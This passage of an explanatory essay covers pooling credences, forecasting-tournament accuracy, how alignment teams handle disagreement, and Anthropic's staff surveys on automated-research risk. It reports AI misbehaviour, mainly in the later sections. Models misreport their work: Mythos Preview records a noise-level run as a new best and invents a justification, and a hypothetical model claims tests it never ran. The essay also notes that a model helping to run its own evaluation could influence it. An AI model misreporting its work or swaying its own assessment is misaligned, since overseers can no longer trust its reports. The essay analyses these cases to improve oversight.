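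Policies can also be harder to combine than credences. If one worldview favors going left and the other favors going right, splitting a budget between them won't help. Ngo thinks such cases are rare because people usually have many options. One reader objected that Ngo was treating worldviews as sealed boxes when people should examine the reasons behind them. Most worldviews, this reader argued, include strong claims about only a few things, so someone who understands those reasons can often use both worldviews and look closely at the few places where they conflict. Ngo agreed that examining the reasons is better when there is time.

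### A plan worth $455 or $275

An example from a later online discussion of deference shows how pooling numbers one at a time can go wrong. In it, you think a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would then earn $1,000. Experts think it has a 10% chance and would earn only $100. You give the two views equal weight.

The plan is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 on your view and 0.1 × $100 = $10 on the experts', for an average of $455. But if you first average the chances (50%) and the payoffs ($550) and then multiply them, you get $275.

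Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately leaves out $180 because the view with the higher chance also has the higher payoff. Each chance is 0.4 away from the average chance, and each payoff is $450 away from the average payoff, so the missing amount is 0.4 × $450 = $180.

The commenter who proposed the example concluded that people should very rarely base decisions on all-things-considered credences, but that doesn't follow. If the two views are equally likely to be right, 50% is the correct credence that the plan will work. The mistake is to multiply it by $550. Success is nine times as likely on your view as on the experts', so if the plan does work, your view is 90% likely to be right. The expected payoff given success is therefore 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and the plan's expected value is half of that, $455. The post's author made a similar reply, using an object sticking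 out of the ground that might be a treasure chest or a boulder. A chest may be easier to dig up than a boulder and is the only one worth digging up, and ordinary expected-value reasoning can account for both facts.

The error can also make a plan look too good. In an example of Ngo's, one worldview implies that you would probably get into a certain university and regret going, and the other that you would love it but have almost no chance of getting in. Suppose the first gives you a 90% chance of a place worth −5 to you, the second gives you a 10% chance of a place worth 25, and the burden of applying counts as −3. Applying is worth −7.5 on the first view and −0.5 on the second, so both advise against it. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately gives a 50% chance of a place worth 10, which makes applying look worth +2.

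The commenter also thought that being right usually creates more value when it means defying a consensus. That may be true of start-ups, where a good idea that everyone shares has probably been taken, but it isn't true everywhere. Another reader gave the example of a pilot considering a way of landing that 99% of pilots think is unreasonable. The pilot has little to gain by being right and a great deal to lose by being wrong.

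### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Whether a group pools whole worldviews or divides its budget among them, it must decide how much weight to give each one. The largest attempt to learn whether forecasting records can supply these weights was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these threats, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again before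 everyone submitted new forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts and superforecasters finished far apart. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for being persuasive.

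So the participants mostly didn't conciliate, but the tournament is weak evidence about what people do after fully exchanging their reasons. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow, written discussions with a dozen or so people, most of them anonymous. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another wondered whether putting people in teams had made them stubborn. Participants may also have doubted that they were peers, since experts could point to their knowledge and superforecasters to their scores.

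The experts weren't a random sample of their fields, either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about such risks. About half the experts dropped out. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. The format of the question probably sways experts and superforecasters less, but the result is a reason not to read too much into the difference between 1% and 6%.

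### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about the near future, so that the Institute could later check who had been right. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

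| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions aren't independent tests, because anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done better on all of them. If they were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The true figure may be closer to the ratio for a single question, which ranges from about 2 to 4.

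The experts also expected fast progress where it didn't happen. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected most technologies to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so.

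Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than any difference between the groups. This supports pooling forecasts on short-range questions, but is little help in deciding whose forecasts to favour.

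The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. With only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, the scores are probably a rough measure of skill, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, these results don't support the claim that better forecasters take one side or the other on AI.

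Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. The Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) it reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. Nobody can tell from the benchmark errors how much earlier those dates should be, because people disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about general intelligence.

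### Being wrong without being irrational

Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that people are too quick to conclude that someone who was wrong reasoned badly. They might conclude this about forecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later, or about Yudkowsky when he expected everyone to be dead within a decade. In one test, 200 people guessed which of two American cities had more people. They were 75% confident on average and right 45% of the time. Psychologists often take such results to show that people are more confident than their evidence warrants. Dorst replies that researchers would first have to work out how often a rational person with the same evidence would have been right.

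Someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook will get many answers wrong without reasoning badly. Good reasoning can also produce miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and you draw one without looking. Before tossing it ten times, you should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But the tosses will all land heads or all land tails, so your ten forecasts are certain to be miscalibrated.

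Forecasts that rest on a single theory tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a well-calibrated researcher makes five predictions, each at 80%. If they are independent, the chance that at least three fail is about 6%. If instead all five will succeed if one idea is right and fail if it is wrong, and that idea is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five fail is 20%. Such a run of failures should lower a group's opinion of her idea, but it is much weaker evidence about her judgement in general. The same applies to the forecasters who missed four AI results in a row.

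Another of Dorst's examples, which applies directly to Garfinkel's list, is that a person will look overconfident if someone picks out only the questions she got wrong, however rational she was. Garfinkel warned readers that he had cherry-picked his examples, and nobody can calculate how often Yudkowsky has been right without the predictions Garfinkel left out. Garfinkel answers that you couldn't find a mistake like founding an organisation to prevent a catastrophe that never came in just anyone's past, and that Yudkowsky's earlier prediction closely resembles his current one. That seems a fair reason for some suspicion.

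Dorst calls calibration scores a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were, and so to how to do better. A group deciding whose numbers to use isn't assigning blame, so it should correct for errors from the student's outdated textbook even though she did nothing wrong. It should also check whether she has since bought a new one.

### Scoring the author of a new theory

Forecasts can help a group choose between two theories only where the theories' predictions differ. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, despite disagreeing widely about extinction. If both sides give an outcome a probability of 0.6, its occurrence doesn't change the odds between their theories, and more questions like it wouldn't either. If one side gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the event's occurrence triples the odds in the first side's favor.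 Before comparing records, a group should therefore ask the rival authors to find questions on which they differ.

Even a good question can move the odds much more if it resolves one way than the other. One question in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the odds will move towards the experts by a factor of 9. If it doesn't, they will move towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. People who overestimate the chance of an unlikely event can therefore be wrong for a long time with almost no effect on their scores. By contrast, someone who gives a disaster a 90% chance within ten years will score much worse than a rival who gave it 10% if the disaster doesn't happen. But predictions of human extinction can only ever be recorded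 as failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

A long record on short-range questions can still show that when someone says 90%, she is usually right about 60% of the time. A group can then correct her figure before relying on it, as the laboratory could with Carla's. This is close to what Ngo recommended for Yudkowsky. The correction works best if her new claims resemble her old ones, and a claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet may not. The record also can't show whether she has had an idea that nobody else would have had, because a forecasting tournament scores answers to questions that someone else thought to ask. To find that out, the group has to read her arguments or pay someone to test them.

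## How alignment teams can handle disagreement

Alignment researchers can seldom judge each other well by track record. Their largest question is whether systems far more capable than today's will do what people intend, and nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet. That is partly why Garfinkel and Ngo ended up arguing over predictions from Yudkowsky's youth. Teams can test smaller questions, such as whether a change in training stops a model from inventing test results, but someone who is good at answering those may have no special insight into the larger one.

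Time may also be short, which favours picking one theory even though scarce feedback favours keeping several going. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Some decisions are also permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies, so the unilateralist's curse applies whenever several teams could each publish something dangerous.

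### Whether researchers need views of their own

People who enter the field are often told to form an inside view, their own argument for why a problem or approach matters. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda says he nearly left the field because of this advice. He thought he had to work out which research agendas were worthwhile before taking a permanent job, though the capable people he met disagreed with each other. He later worked on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) at Anthropic, and still deferred to others on many points.

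Nanda considers four reasons for forming an inside view. He doubts it would make his beliefs much more accurate, because he can easily find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer and average their opinions. He accepts that independent thinkers help a community notice its mistakes, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. He cares more about motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and about research quality, because a researcher's sense of why her work matters guides many small decisions every day.

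His doubt about truth is hard to reconcile with another piece of his advice. Before deferring to someone, he asks whether they would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because a mathematician learns when a proof fails. On the largest questions, alignment researchers are more like the philosophers. A newcomer should therefore be less confident in the experts' average view than she would be in mathematics, though this doesn't mean she should trust herself instead, since she gets no more feedback than they do.

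Nanda imagines ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who trusts them equally should give each view a credence of 0.1, but he thinks she will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random and works entirely within that person's view. This is right if the chance of success rises more than proportionally with time spent on an agenda. Suppose a year on the correct agenda has a 30% chance of success, and a tenth of a year has a 1% chance. Someone who picks one agenda at random then has a 0.1 × 0.30 = 3% chance of success, while someone who divides the year among all ten has a 1% chance. If the chance of success rose in proportion to time, both would have a 3% chance. Ten newcomers who each picked at random would cover only about 6.5 of the ten agendas on average, so they should tell each other what they have chosen.

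When Nanda repeated his doubts in a later guide to forming inside views, Rohin Shah replied that the guide mostly left out the best reason to form one, which is to do better research. In Shah's example, Alice is an alignment expert and Bob is a newcomer who trusts her. He asks her what to work on, and she says robustness, which roughly means getting a network to behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Her answer rests on a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might help. Bob doesn't have that picture, so if he starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind.

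Suppose Bob comes to favour impact regularisation, which penalises a system for causing large side effects, while Alice favours robustness. If he had to bet on who was right, he should bet on Alice. But Shah guesses that Bob would have perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness and a 50% chance on impact regularisation. Suppose also that progress is worth 10 on the more important topic and 1 on the other, and that Bob is 90% confident that Alice has chosen correctly. For Bob, working on robustness then has an expected value of 0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09, and working on impact regularisation has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.95.

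Shah adds that Bob might do even better by carrying out Alice's agenda with her as his mentor. On these numbers, that beats Bob's own idea if mentoring raises his chance of progress from 1% to more than about 10%. So the argument is strongest for people who work alone. A junior team member loses much less by deferring about what to work on, because her senior colleagues can correct her small decisions.

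Nanda agreed that people who want to lead alignment research need an inside view, whether or not it makes their beliefs more accurate, and said he had understated this. He had been writing partly for people in policy, operations and community building, who also feel pressure to form one. Shah thinks these people need only understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. Both also think nobody can work everything out from scratch. Shah, for example, has an inside view about one method of forecasting AI progress but takes the data on how fast computers improve from other people.

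Nanda and Shah differ over how to form an overall view. Nanda advises people to do research and talk to others, and in the long run to spend perhaps 10% of their time on high-level thinking. Shah formed his overall view by reading and thinking for months, and believes that research experience mostly teaches people about their own topic. If Shah is right, an interpretability researcher may be the best judge of why a model gave a certain answer, but no better than her colleagues at judging whether to release the model.

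### How varied the field is

Even people who have worked out their own views may have drawn on the same few sources. According to Transformer, donors with ties to effective altruism fund much non-profit AI safety work. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 towards groups preparing for very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some mostly live with, date and talk to each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger.

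Transformer argues that a few ideas can come to dominate a field like this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers compare work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to studies of ape language from fifty years ago. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers that claim to find scheming, and that people who worry about rogue AI may read too much into what they see.

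This is better evidence of narrow social ties than of narrow opinions. The article relies largely on interviews and doesn't count the people working on each agenda. Hendrycks is a prominent safety researcher who opposes the trend, and Nanda met so many able people with contradictory views that he despaired of choosing between them. Google DeepMind was also pulling back from some of its interpretability work when the article appeared. But people who disagree about methods can share an assumption, such as that human-level AI is only a few years away, and their agreement is weaker evidence for it if they all got it from the same friends.

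Outsiders may also hear less disagreement than there is. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose half of a company's papers on a method are pessimistic, and its reviewers approve every optimistic paper but only a fifth of the pessimistic ones. Then one in six published papers will be pessimistic.

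### When disagreement improves the work

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) expect differences of perspective to help most with tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that depend on knowledge only some people have, and to help little with routine work. They argue that disagreement also matters for questions with right and wrong answers, although it is commonly assumed to matter only for subjective ones, such as whether a comment is offensive. For example, in red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses, an engineer may miss a weakness that is obvious to someone who knows how criminals work.

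In one example, an evaluator sees that a model's output threatens people's privacy because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine it with. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard her finding. Suppose she has an 80% chance of noticing such a problem and each of five colleagues has a 10% chance, independently. The probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9⁵ = 88%, but the probability that a majority of four or more do is less than 1%.

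A lone objection should make the team investigate, but it shouldn't block a release by itself. If each of the six members independently raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models, at least one of them will object to about 26% of safe models. The investigation may not take long once the dissenter has told the others about the datasets.

Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise the common practice of having people judge in isolation and then averaging their answers or taking a vote. They think the benefits of disagreement come from interaction, because people give better reasons when they expect to be challenged, and they can learn from each other's reasons. A team can still keep the benefits of independent judgment if its members write down estimates and reasons alone, then argue, and then estimate again. It should keep the individual answers on file so that later readers can see any split and be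 less confident in the result. These steps don't require a team to protect every minority view, and Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not all of them merit protection.

### How Anthropic treated dissent in its staff surveys

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated tests for this ability that the tests could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a staff survey. According to the model's system card, which describes its tests, none of the 16 survey participants believed Opus 4.6 could do this with current or near-future scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks).

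METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at "none". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up. The lowest answer available was that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold within three months, meaning a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly said that the chance was below 50%, so METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people had put it below 50% after follow-up and one hadn't directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to make this change in its risk report.

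METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, contacting only people who gave worrying answers creates a bias. Suppose that four of 16 people really think the chance is at least 50%, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the four and three of the other twelve will then give the worrying answer. If the company contacts only those six, three will correct themselves, and it will report three worried people when there are four. That is closer than the six it would have reported without following up, but this method corrects only mistaken worrying answers. To get the right count, the company would have to contact the other ten people as well.

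The survey's answer options also hid a lot of disagreement. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more respondents and more neutral wording, since the survey's title and opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field.

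For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and published the split. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had the time before, but it didn't follow up this time. Publishing the split is an improvement, because readers can see the dissent and judge Anthropic's reason for discounting it. That reason isn't very strong, since the earlier follow-up could hardly have raised the number of worried people.

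A similar bias affected another check on the same model. A passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. It acknowledged that looking only at positive claims introduced some selection bias. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company for more detail about its staff survey, including the exact question and how long people spent answering.

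Anthropic didn't base its decisions on the surveys alone. For Opus 4.6, an internal team independently criticised the capability findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made the decision. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the main finding as the officer's qualitative judgement, based on talking to staff and watching how research was going. That may well be better than counting 18 opinions, but outsiders can't check it, so the published dissent is more useful to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later decision to raise a risk level was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, which gives readers a reason to treat the rating as less certain.

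### AI systems as members of the group

AI systems already do some of the judging in alignment work. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, often under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, though it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists Claude's own review of the alignment assessment in its contents.

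In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should let a reliable system's judgement replace their own. The argument for doing so, which also underlies Zagzebski's preemption thesis, is that overruling a better judge usually makes things worse. This argument may be even stronger for AI, which doesn't get tired or have a career to protect.

Lange rejects it. He worries that a system with an excellent record will seem infallible, so that users assume it has already taken account of whatever they know. Its mistakes can be hard to spot, because its output shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that gives a person away. And many systems give no reasons, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a system's diagnosis ends up with no reasoning at all. He would have users treat the output as one reason among others, and withhold or reconsider deference in four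 situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and her own opinion no longer affects how confident she is. This makes Lange's rule closer to the view he rejects than his description suggests. But Ash did better by giving Violet's answer 90% confidence when they agreed and 63% when they didn't, and a researcher could treat a system's answers in the same way.

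In alignment, the first condition rules out deference on the largest questions, because nobody has the answers needed to validate a system's judgement. Teams can defer more on narrow tasks that they can check, provided they do check. In an example from Anthropic, a user working with Mythos Preview suggested that a program didn't need certain placeholder messages. The model agreed and made up a reason why they were there. It then reversed itself, relying on an outdated passage it recalled from the documentation. The user asked for a test, which showed that the messages were unnecessary. Counting the model's two answers as separate opinions would have produced a tie, when a single test could settle the question.

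In another example, after optimising some code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It recorded one run as a new best, although that run was only about two standard deviations faster than average. If timing errors follow a normal curve, there is a 97% chance of at least one run that fast in 160 attempts. A colleague who saw only the record would think the code had improved.

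Adding copies of a model helps less than adding independent judges, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8. By the earlier formula for averaging, *n* copies are equivalent to 1/(0.8 + 0.2/*n*) independent judges, so ten copies are equivalent to 1.22 judges and a hundred to 1.25. If a team of six people asked ten copies and counted each as a member, it would give ten-sixteenths of the weight to little more than one opinion. Fazelpour and Fleisher also cite research on perspectives that language models leave out, and concerns that the models are especially prone to echo users' views on contested questions. A team should therefore ask a model for its estimate before telling it what anyone thinks, and count all copies of a model as one member. It would also be unwise to rely on a model to explain its own misbehavior.

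### A team of six

Suppose six researchers are studying a model that sometimes tells users it has tested a program when it hasn't. Four favour explanation A, that training taught the model to write reports that look finished because the graders rarely checked them. The other two favour explanation B, that the model loses track of long tasks and mistakes planned steps for completed ones. Assume exactly one explanation is right. The team has retrained the model with stricter grading, which will fix the problem if A is right but not if B is, and must now decide whether to release the new version.

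Before discussing it, all six write down their credence in A, their main reason and where they got it. This stops the first speakers from starting a cascade. It also shows whether three of the four are relying on the same person's analysis. They then argue, and each writes down a second credence. If anyone's answer needs clarifying, they ask everybody to clarify theirs, so that they don't repeat Anthropic's one-sided follow-up. The second credences might be 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

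The team uses the average of these credences, 0.6, to decide whether to release the new version. Suppose that releasing it does 1 unit of good if A is right and 2 units of harm if B is right, because users will trust reports that are still false. Release is worthwhile only if the credence in A is above 2/3. Release would win a vote four to two, but at 0.6 its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the team should wait. (Averaging the log odds gives 0.61, which leads to the same decision.) A vote ignores how far each member is from the threshold: the four in favor are only slightly above it, while the other two are well below it. Members can keep their own views of A, but none of them may release the model alone, since the harm would fall on people outside the team.

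While the team waits, it divides its work. The table shows the team's chance of establishing the right explanation in time if each person working on that explanation has an independent 30% or 5% chance of doing so.

| People on A | People on B | 30% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 52.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 61.9% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 66.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 65.7% | 14.3% |

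At 30%, the best division has two people on B. These should be the two dissenters, because they are likely to look harder for evidence in its favour than someone who doubts it. The team should also fix B's share of the effort in advance, so that they don't drop it after one discouraging week. In the bandit simulations, groups that pooled their opinions and always followed the current favourite did worst.

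A fixed share needs an end, or it could protect a hopeless theory indefinitely. The two sides therefore look for a result on which they differ. If B is right, false reports should almost disappear when the original model does tasks short enough for it to keep track of. Suppose both sides agree that A predicts false reports on 10% of short tasks and B predicts 1%. They will run 100 short tasks, and they agree on what to do next:

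- With five or more false reports, they stop working on B.
- With three or fewer, they stop working on A.
- With exactly four, which is about equally likely on either explanation, they run another 100.

The chance of wrongly dropping B if it is right is only 0.3%, and the chance of wrongly dropping A if it is right is 0.8%. Both sides have to agree on the rule before they see the result, since afterwards either could find a reason to explain it away. The rule also protects the two dissenters from colleagues who want them to stop sooner. Assuming one of the two explanations is right, five false reports would raise the credence in A from 0.6 to about 0.95, and six would raise it above 0.99. Both figures are well above 2/3, so the team could release the new version in either case.

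Keeping two people on B is a worthwhile precaution even for a team with a deadline, unless the team is fairly sure that its problem is very hard to solve in the time available. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might think there was no time to stand around writing. The last column of the table partly supports the objection that a team with a deadline doesn't have time for this. When each person has only a 5% chance of success in the time available, the team does best with everyone on A. But it loses less than one percentage point by keeping two people on B, and it gains 13 points by doing so when each person's chance is 30%.

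The objection is stronger when a project needs a minimum number of people. If a fix needs all six people to meet the deadline, splitting up would guarantee failure, so the team should put everyone on the likelier explanation. Even then, it should first run any quick test that could prove that choice wrong. A test with a hundred short tasks may take a day, while a wrong choice would waste all the remaining time.

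A deadline can also change the release decision. If waiting would do 0.3 units of harm, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.57, and the team should release the model at a credence of 0.6. People who want to release it have a reason to overstate the harm of waiting, so the six should also estimate that harm privately before discussing it.
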